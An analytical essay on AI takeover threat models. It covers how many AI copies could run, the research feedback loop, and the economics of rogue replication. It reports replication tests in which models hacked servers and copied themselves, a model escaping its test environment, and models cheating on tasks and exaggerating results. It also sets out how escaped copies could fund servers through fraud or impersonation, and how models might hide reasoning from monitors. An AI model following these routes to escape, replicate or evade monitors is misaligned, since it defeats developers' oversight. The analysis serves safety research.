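The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption and quickly hand authority to AI. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects it to fail against much smarter systems, much as excellent computer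 security doesn't free an intelligence agency from worrying about spies among its own staff.

That concession matters for Karnofsky's argument, which assumes AIs with only human-level ability, the kind that controls are most likely to stop. His case therefore holds only if people apply the controls badly or the copies are numerous enough to overwhelm them. He suggests that AIs could greatly outnumber the people working on cybersecurity, but defenders could also run copies if they could trust those copies.

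Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outperform trained humans at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Whether AI can far outperform humans at such tasks matters a lot for Bostrom's argument but very little for Karnofsky's.

The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether AI will start improving itself in a loop within the next two to ten years. They also disagree about how much weight to give the danger of misaligned goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research could show the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, but governments still have to prepare for it. In a follow-up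 essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Better estimates of the number of copies are unlikely to change many minds on either side.

Even well-coordinated copies would need physical means. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expects the lack of such means to be the main bottleneck once AI surpasses people at mental work. He thinks superintelligent AIs would first use the human economy. They could pay millions of people to build things and coach unskilled workers through each step by phone. Their owners could buy car factories and convert them to make robots, which would then build more factories.

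Kokotajlo bases his upper bound on the speed of growth on nature, where grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in a few hours. These examples show that physics allows rapid doubling, but they give little idea of how long it would take to design and build machines that could do it. He also assumes superintelligence. Human-level copies would probably face something closer to the usual delays for prototypes, supplies and permits, and would depend on human workers who could stop cooperating if they learned the purpose of the work.

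A huge workforce is also hard to organize. A thousand researchers have to divide up problems, avoid duplicating work and wait for each other's results, whereas mining robots can all do the same job side by side. Copies that understand each other well might coordinate better than people do, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

### Weak copies may come first

Lukas Finnveden draws a more hopeful conclusion from the cost gap in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), the source of the estimate that the world could produce at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it can afford to train.

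Finnveden compares this output with human research. If 100,000 people were doing AI research at any moment, 23 million tokens a second would come to 230 tokens per second for each of them. If a token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thought, AI would contribute far more than people. So when AI first overtakes human researchers in total, the average token should still be worth much less than a second of human thought. The AIs would make up the difference by reasoning at length, splitting problems into small parts and generating many solutions to choose from.

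People could follow most of this work, because a weak model would rarely make a leap that a person couldn't. Finnveden therefore expects many weak AIs to be easier to align than a few brilliant ones that produce the same amount of useful output. Karnofsky's scenario starts later, when each copy can already match a person. Finnveden expects the full alignment problem to arrive soon after the easier period, so the delay helps only if people use the weaker AIs to gain more time or make progress on safety.

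Training could destroy this advantage. If developers reward a whole group of AIs for its final results, its members may learn to communicate in strings of numbers or hide messages in ordinary English (steganography). Finnveden hoped developers would avoid such training because large groups are expensive to run. He also suggested rewarding proposals that people find convincing after careful study, without trying them out. This gives the AIs less reason to manipulate events in the real world, but developers would have to judge a program without running it, which would put them at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

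Reasoning models weakened part of the case. A commenter on the essay later noted that extra inference compute had improved both the quality and the quantity of models' work, so the future might not look like "lots of mediocre thinking". Finnveden answered that a long chain of weak steps still fits that description. He conceded that OpenAI might have trained o3 on final results enough to undo the hope that developers would avoid such training, but he still expected people to be able to understand the models' reasoning and judge their arguments.

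Finnveden also suggested better measures of danger than token counts. They are the amounts of compute a model uses before it produces something people can understand, before it gets any feedback, and before it gets feedback based on real-world results. He expects danger to grow with each of these, while more total inference adds a lot of usefulness for comparatively little danger. By these measures, a million copies reasoning in plain English could be safer than a thousand that think in an unreadable form and write up their conclusions once a week.

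In September 2025, Kokotajlo described models that wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating on programming tasks, which suggests that at least some of their reasoning was still readable. People in the industry had told him that less readable reasoning seemed a couple of years away. He also warned against training a model to avoid thoughts that a monitoring tool flags as deceptive, because the model would partly learn to have those thoughts without triggering the tool.

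Someone also has to read the reasoning, and at 300 words a minute, checking 23 million tokens a second would take about 3.5 million people reading at the same time. AI monitors would have to do almost all of the reading, so Finnveden's hope also depends on those monitors not colluding with the models they watch.

### Starting with a thousand, a million or 300 million copies

To compare different starting populations, suppose that each copy uses one H100-equivalent, costs $2 an hour and works nonstop, which is 4.2 times the hours of a full-time employee. If the growth rate Epoch AI measured continues, the world will have about 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

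| Copies at the start | Equivalent full-time workers | Chip rental per year | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,200 | $18 million | 0.002% |
| 1 million | 4.2 million | $18 billion | 2% |
| 300 million | 1.3 billion | $5.3 trillion | More than five times the total |

The second column compares hours of work. It assumes that an hour of a copy's work is as good as an hour of a skilled person's, which Karnofsky's argument also requires.

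A thousand copies would be fewer than the staff of one large company, so to take over they would need either the superior abilities that Bostrom describes or a way to multiply. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs, and worries that an escaped AI could use the rest of the hardware. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Money might not slow the growth much. A copy that earned $50 an hour could pay for 25 copies, so a thousand could become a million after little more than two rounds of reinvestment. It would be harder to find that much paid work and rent that many chips without anyone noticing.

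A leading company could already afford a million copies of an AI model. The chips would cost less than half of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The copies would work more hours than the US armed forces, but less than 0.1 percent of the hours that the world's working-age population could work, so they couldn't win by numbers alone. Their access would matter more than their number, because copies that write a company's software and run its security would have far better opportunities to take over than copies that only talk to customers.

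A population of a million copies could still grow, but perhaps not quickly. If it kept a constant share of the world's capacity to run agents, and that capacity continued to grow 4.6-fold a year, reaching 300 million would take almost four years. Rival developers would probably have similar systems long before then. To grow faster, the copies would have to take chips from other users.

With 300 million copies, Karnofsky's comparison with humanity works almost from the start, because they would do as much work as a quarter of the world's working-age population. No training cluster could run that many copies of a 2026 frontier model, so reaching that number would take either models that need less compute to run or several more years of chip production. The copies would also be spread across many owners and countries. Shutting them down could mean stopping much of the economy, and they might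 not need a hidden headquarters. The danger would then depend mainly on whether the copies shared a goal that conflicted with human control, which can't be inferred from their number.

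## Would many copies speed up AI research?

The number of copies could grow without any new chips if the copies found ways to run their own model with less compute. This is a large part of AI research, and a company that has just trained a capable model can immediately put copies to work on it.

### The feedback loop

Software progress is any improvement in AI that needs no extra hardware, such as better training methods, better data or more efficient code. If it halves the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, all looking for the next improvement. The company could instead use the freed compute to train a better model, then run about as many copies as before, each a stronger researcher.

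Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh the two effects with a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

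To double software efficiency again, the copies have to raise total effort by a factor of 2^(1/r), but there are now twice as many of them. Therefore:

- length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for five doublings, if the first takes six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 186 |
| 1 | Equally long | 30 |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 24 |
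| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 17 |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of about 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate at all. They also model how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over completely (between 2 and 32 times) and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

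The estimates of r come from historical data, in which the number of researchers and the number of chips grew together. If the additional chips caused much of the progress, doubling only the researchers would produce less progress than r implies.

### Experiments need chips too

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it. Extra copies of an AI can suggest more ideas, but they may have to wait for chips to test them on.

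In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 6 percent of its compute to run 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027 and 35 percent, equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, for experiments. Divided evenly, that gives each copy fewer than eight chips for experiments, compared with 2,300 per researcher if the company had 1,000 human researchers and no AI ones. Eight chips can complete a training run about one two-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a week, and a copy would need 39 years to repeat the full run.

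The scenario takes the shortage into account. By September 2027, its 300,000 copies are better researchers than any human and think about 50 times as fast, which makes them equivalent to at least 15 million people. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough compute for experiments. Compared with 1,000 human researchers, that is 15,000 times the labour for 50 times the pace. A simple formula fits these numbers:

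- pace of research = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a), with a at about 0.4

If experiment compute stays fixed, the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to a × r > 1. If a is 0.4, r would have to exceed 2.5, about twice Davidson and Houlden's central estimate.

Copies could get around the shortage by thinking longer before each experiment, stopping failing runs early, or testing ideas on very small models. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed for every experiment and every copy, both inputs double and the condition goes back to r > 1. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers might be able to trust only experiments close to the size of the best models. In that case, these savings wouldn't help much.

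In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour is a good substitute for compute. In a second version, which assumes that experiments need more compute as the leading models grow, the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and they can't settle whether that assumption is right.

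An episode at OpenAI suggests that the company's researchers could already use more chips than they have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, after finding signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company allowed researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the loss.

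### What AI agents contributed in 2026

By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives newer figures from a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. In October, agents worked an average of 5.7 days per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

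Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 working days gives roughly $53 an hour, close to the bottom of the range for a human software engineer. The figure is rough because it mixes a median with an average. OpenAI can also run these agents on its own model for the cost of the chips rather than at list prices.

The agents' success rate depends on the task. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed during the year.

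People still made most of the important decisions. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment and, when discussing ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, credited them to humans. But they also said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

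The best evidence on whether models are improving faster, which none of the figures above measures, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

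METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. The guess is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also cover only well-specified tasks, and the acceleration figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

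OpenAI's models show a sharper change on another measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models, before post-training, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. More compute or more suitable data could cause this without any help from AIs doing research, so it is weaker evidence for the loop than METR's study.

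Agents have done worst at carrying out research from beginning to end. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models try to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

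*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The unpublished paper's authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering on two such papers without help, but the authors rejected both results.

This evidence is limited to one invented method and two papers, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than some of those tested. For now, though, copies mainly speed up building and running experiments. Adding more copies lengthens the queue for chips unless the copies also get better at choosing what to test.

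### When might AI take over the research?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Their forecasts had barely changed by August but changed substantially in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

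*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The increase of 0.7 is about 80 percent of the extra 0.9. *AI 2027* placed the same speed-up five months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

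The forecast relies heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's comparison across developers, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. How much that would delay the forecast depends on how the speed-up grows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will automate coding, and its preferred method assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate. On that assumption, going from 1.3 to 1.7 takes little more than one doubling, from 0.3 to 0.7, so the error would delay the automation of coding but not rule it out.

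Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Both sides consider an explosion by 2028 a real possibility, so they disagree less about the next few years than their headline dates suggest.

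Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about what many copies could achieve while the supply of chips for experiments stays roughly the same. This matters more than any disagreement about how many copies the chips can run, which is probably small. In essays for Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil argued that research labour and compute are complements, so a huge increase in AI researchers would soon run into a shortage of compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project also expects a shortage, but thinks that enough very good researchers could still speed up progress many times over.

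The acceleration at Anthropic fits both views. With *a* at 0.4, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires slightly less than four times the research labour, which agents could plausibly supply already. A tenfold speed-up would take about 300 times the labour, and a fiftyfold one more than 15,000 times. Only cheap inference could provide so many researchers, and nobody yet knows whether the formula holds at that scale. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this is little evidence about the much larger increases that an explosion would require.

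### Less time before a far stronger model

The loop matters for takeover mainly because it shortens the time between the first model that can do AI research and a much more capable one. With a fixed cluster, algorithmic progress at its recent pace would take about four years to offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task. If the copies made research ten times as fast, that would take about five months.

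Faster research would leave people less time to assess each new model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At ten times the usual pace, a company would make about two years' worth of progress in that time, so outside reviewers would be describing models it had long since replaced. A smaller version of this problem already exists. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's models of mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

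Other companies' AI systems would also be less able to keep the leader's in check. If research moved ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the leader's copies might face no rival of similar ability. The period in which many weak copies do useful work that people can still follow would also be shorter. Lukas Finnveden hoped to use that period for safety research. Copies could do some of that research themselves, but people would have to trust results they had less time to check.

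Even with many copies, AI research still requires experiments, so whoever controls the chips can slow it by refusing to run them. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident. But when it restricted work on Astra in August, most of the chips went to other models. To slow research as a whole, a limit would have to cover all of a company's experiments, and probably those of its competitors too.

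## Could a misaligned AI run copies of itself outside its developer's hardware?

A developer can shut down copies of its AI only on chips it controls. Copies running elsewhere would escape that control but lose the free computing power they had inside the company. They would have to either earn enough to rent hardware or take over other people's machines.

The usual name for this danger, "rogue replication", comes from METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It also describes how developers have since given this threat less weight. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI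 moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

To keep copies of itself running outside its developer's hardware, a misaligned AI would need a set of its weights, hardware that can run them, a way to keep that hardware, and replacements for the copies people shut down. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights.

### What one server costs and how many copies it runs

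DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because its size and running costs are public. Its weights take up about 865 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. That is too much for the memory of a server with eight H100s, but a server with eight H200s can hold the weights and have about 250 gigabytes left for the copies' working memory. NVIDIA lists configurations with eight H200s or eight of the newer B200s, but the H200 version can handle only about 86,000 tokens of context, compared with a million on B200s. Lambda, another cloud company, lists a B200 server as the minimum.

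Spheron charged $38.40 an hour for the H200 server in early November 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts that month's median posted price for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, at $5.45 per chip-hour. At that price, eight chips cost $43.60 an hour. The group also includes a consumer graphics card, so a typical B200 may cost more.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports that each chip processes 1,599 tokens a second when every user gets 50. As in SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek R1, only one token in nine is output, and the rest is input. A chip therefore writes about 178 tokens a second, enough for 3.6 copies, and eight chips run about 28. The same calculation at other speeds gives:

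| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | Copies per eight B200s | Rent per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | $0.67 |
| 50 | 28 | $1.56 |
| 75 | 33 | $1.32 |
| 100 | 17 | $2.56 |
| 200 | 0.9 | $48 |

The number of copies is higher at 75 tokens a second than at 50 because SemiAnalysis got its best results at the higher speeds with different software. Someone who installed the model without much care could easily run only half the copies these chips can support.

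An AI that had to run its own affairs would work more like a coding agent than a chatbot. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions, averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request, and lets the system reuse text it has already processed. Forkast reports a best result of 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power, at 20 tokens a second each, on Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks, roughly 20 times the H200's result. At the H200's rated 700 watts per chip, an eight-chip H200 server would support about 26 agents, for about $1.50 an hour each.

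If a GB300 chip draws about a kilowatt, it supports around 90 agents, so at $5.45 an hour for the chip, each agent costs about 6 cents an hour. Nvidia tuned that setup itself, and few tenants could match it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found older H200 chips competitive on cost with a few users, but they run short of memory as users are added, and the delays become unreasonable.

### What the copies would have to earn

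In ordinary work, escaped copies could find it harder to earn $1.56 an hour than a software engineer's pay suggests. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and sell its work, and legitimate sellers have lower costs. SemiAnalysis puts a B200 at $1.73 an hour for the largest cloud companies, which works out to $0.30 per million tokens. Escaped copies paying $5.45 an hour would spend about $0.95 on the same tokens, roughly three times as much.

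Escaped copies would do better at work that legitimate companies refuse, such as fraud, or if they were better than any model on sale. An escaped closed model might have the second advantage. Claude Fable 5 cost over a hundred times as much per business task as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an escaped model would have plenty of room to undercut the developer. But it might need more hardware than DeepSeek's model, and it would first have to get its weights out of the company.

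The first copy would have the hardest time because it would have to cover the server's full cost of $43.60 an hour, or about $380,000 a year, until it could fill the server with other copies that earn money. It would also need a customer account, which it could get through a human ally or, as Cold Takes suggests, by impersonating a customer, since nobody has to show up in person.

### How fast a paying population could grow

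Suppose the copies pay their rent a month in advance and spend everything they earn on more hardware. Then:

- copies next month = copies this month × earnings per copy / rent per copy

At $1.56 an hour, the population stays the same size. At $3.12, it doubles every month, and the 28 copies on one server become a million in about 15 months. At $15.60, it grows tenfold every month and reaches a million in less than five months.

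The formula assumes unlimited customers and chips. A thousand copies would need about 36 servers and $13.6 million a year, so a cloud company could mistake the operation for an ordinary start-up. A million copies would need $13.6 billion a year and about 286,000 B200s. Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, that is slightly more computing power than Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates xAI used at the end of 2025.

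Total income probably limits the population more than income per copy does. If the copies found a type of fraud that brought in $100 million a year, they could pay for about 7,300 copies. Beyond that, new copies would mostly compete with existing copies for the same victims. Several thousand copies could do serious harm and would be hard to find, but that is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's argument.

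### What replication tests have found

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures the separate skills a model needs to obtain weights, obtain compute, install a model on it, and keep access. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining compute and money and struggled with installation and keeping access.

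The tests are simplified, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Completing all four stages in a row is also much harder than completing each one separately. If the stages were independent and a model had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

In 2026, Air and colleagues tested more of the process at once by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model there.

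| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

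GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15 percent of all runs because it refused more than half the time. Even so, the improvement in under a year is large. The smaller Qwen model needs only one A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In a separate test, it started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

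Claude and GPT copied Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. A closed model that escaped this way would produce copies of Qwen, with Qwen's abilities and tendencies. It could give the copies instructions, but they wouldn't automatically share its goals. That weakens the comparison with a million copies of one misaligned mind, unless the open-weight model was misaligned too.

The servers in these tests had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins objects that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself, and that moving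 hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look suspicious. This objection is good for the largest models but weaker for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

None of these results shows that a model would try to replicate without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure and with access to a cluster. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that models might take extra compute for the fairly mundane reason that training rewards them for solving hard problems by whatever means they can find.

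Anthropic has also reported an incident in which Mythos found and exploited real security flaws and got out of its test environment. Air and colleagues point out that the model did not transfer any weights or replicate. The incident is therefore evidence that a model can reach outside systems, but it provides little evidence about whether copies could support themselves there.

### Copies that don't pay rent

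Copies on hijacked machines would have no rent to pay, but defenders would keep removing them. Such a population grows only if:

- machines captured per copy per day × days before removal > 1

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed each copy after 10 days, each would have to capture more than one new machine in that time for their number to grow. In the tests, a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Doubling every hour would turn one copy into almost 17 million in a day, so the supply of suitable machines would limit the spread long before copying speed did.

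Small models could run on far more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, write that such models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices. They expect populations of these models to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. Their forecast assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate and match GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, by the end of 2026. In their test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials.

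The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. The emulated devices had no login protection, and the model directing the process ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, says the experiments showed no self-replication and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. Zhou and Freeman themselves call their success rate an upper bound.

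Speed is an even bigger problem. Copies running on television boxes could be very hard to get rid of, but they could do very little thinking. In another experiment, a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. If this model needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for a software task that takes a person an hour, the 15 boxes would take between three days and a month, assuming the model could do the task at all. Matching the output of one copy running at 50 tokens a second would take about 1,900 boxes.

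### Is there dry tinder everywhere?

Carl Shulman uses "dry tinder" to mean the unused hardware in a world where people deliberately run very few AIs. Karnofsky imagines a single escaped AI that breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then has human allies rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people running a trading business. If even one system escaped, its developer's caution would offer little protection, because the escaped system wouldn't have to be cautious.

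A lot of AI hardware is outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI chips equal to 12 to 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers probably used less than half. That leaves the equivalent of at least 6 to 8 million H100s. If GB200s and GB300s make up 40 percent of this remainder, as they do of the world total, there are 1 to 1.3 million of them outside those labs. At the B200's 3.6 copies per chip, they could run about 4 million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 50 tokens a second each. At the rate of Nvidia's tuned racks, they could run around 100 million, but at only 20 tokens a second each.

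But most of these chips are already in use. According to Epoch AI, the likely uses include recommender systems, image and video generation, and smaller companies' language models. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent.

High prices would stop an unproductive AI more easily than a productive one. If each copy earned $10 an hour, the 3.6 copies on a B200 would earn $36 an hour, more than six times the chip's rental price. They could outbid almost anyone until they ran out of work that paid that well. Shulman's worry also becomes stronger if governments restrict the use of advanced AI but leave the chips running or for sale, because rental prices would fall as competing AIs disappeared.

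Even one percent of those newer outside chips could run about 40,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, working as many hours as 168,000 full-time employees. But Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could cut off any copies they found on their own machines, but the remaining 29 percent, equal to roughly 4 million H100s, has many other owners.

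## What does it cost to adapt or imitate a trained model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training run. Competitors can imitate a closed model through distillation, even without access to its weights.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

By the 6 × N × D rule, for a model with 70 billion parameters:

- pre-training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
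- fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Pre-training takes 150,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning on a hundred million tokens, because it uses 150,000 times as much text. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 would finish the fine-tuning in about 29 hours. In November 2026, Spheron charged $4.80 an hour for an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed. At that price, the fine-tuning costs about $140 and the pre-training about $21 million. A hundred million tokens is as much text as several hundred novels, and many fine-tuning datasets are far smaller.

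Memory can be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training algorithm stores several extra numbers for every parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the example model needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least fourteen H100s.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. The original weights stay fixed, and the algorithm trains only a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model replaces it with:

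- W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. If B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, together they hold 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. Each token still passes through all the original weights, and training still propagates the error back through them. LoRA only skips calculating how to adjust the fixed weights, which cuts the 6 FLOP per parameter to about 4. The example would then cost a little over $90. The finished correction is a small file that anyone with the same base model can add to it.

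A small correction can hold only a limited amount of new information. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but did worse on large ones.

### Where the cheapness ends

Fine-tuning is cheap because the model has already acquired most of the necessary knowledge and abilities in pre-training. A few thousand examples can train it to write in a particular style or apply its existing knowledge to a new kind of question, but they can't add much new knowledge. For skills that depend on trial and error over many steps, developers usually use reinforcement learning, which costs more because the model has to generate its own training data.

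Suppose someone gives the 70-billion-parameter model 10,000 tasks, and it makes 16 attempts at each, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. One round produces 3.2 billion tokens. Generating them takes about 1,200 H100-hours if the chips reach 10 percent of peak speed, and training on them takes about 900 more at 40 percent. At $4.80 an hour, the round costs about $10,000, about 75 times as much as the fine-tuning above. A serious run could need many rounds, and someone has to write the tasks and find a reliable way to score the attempts.

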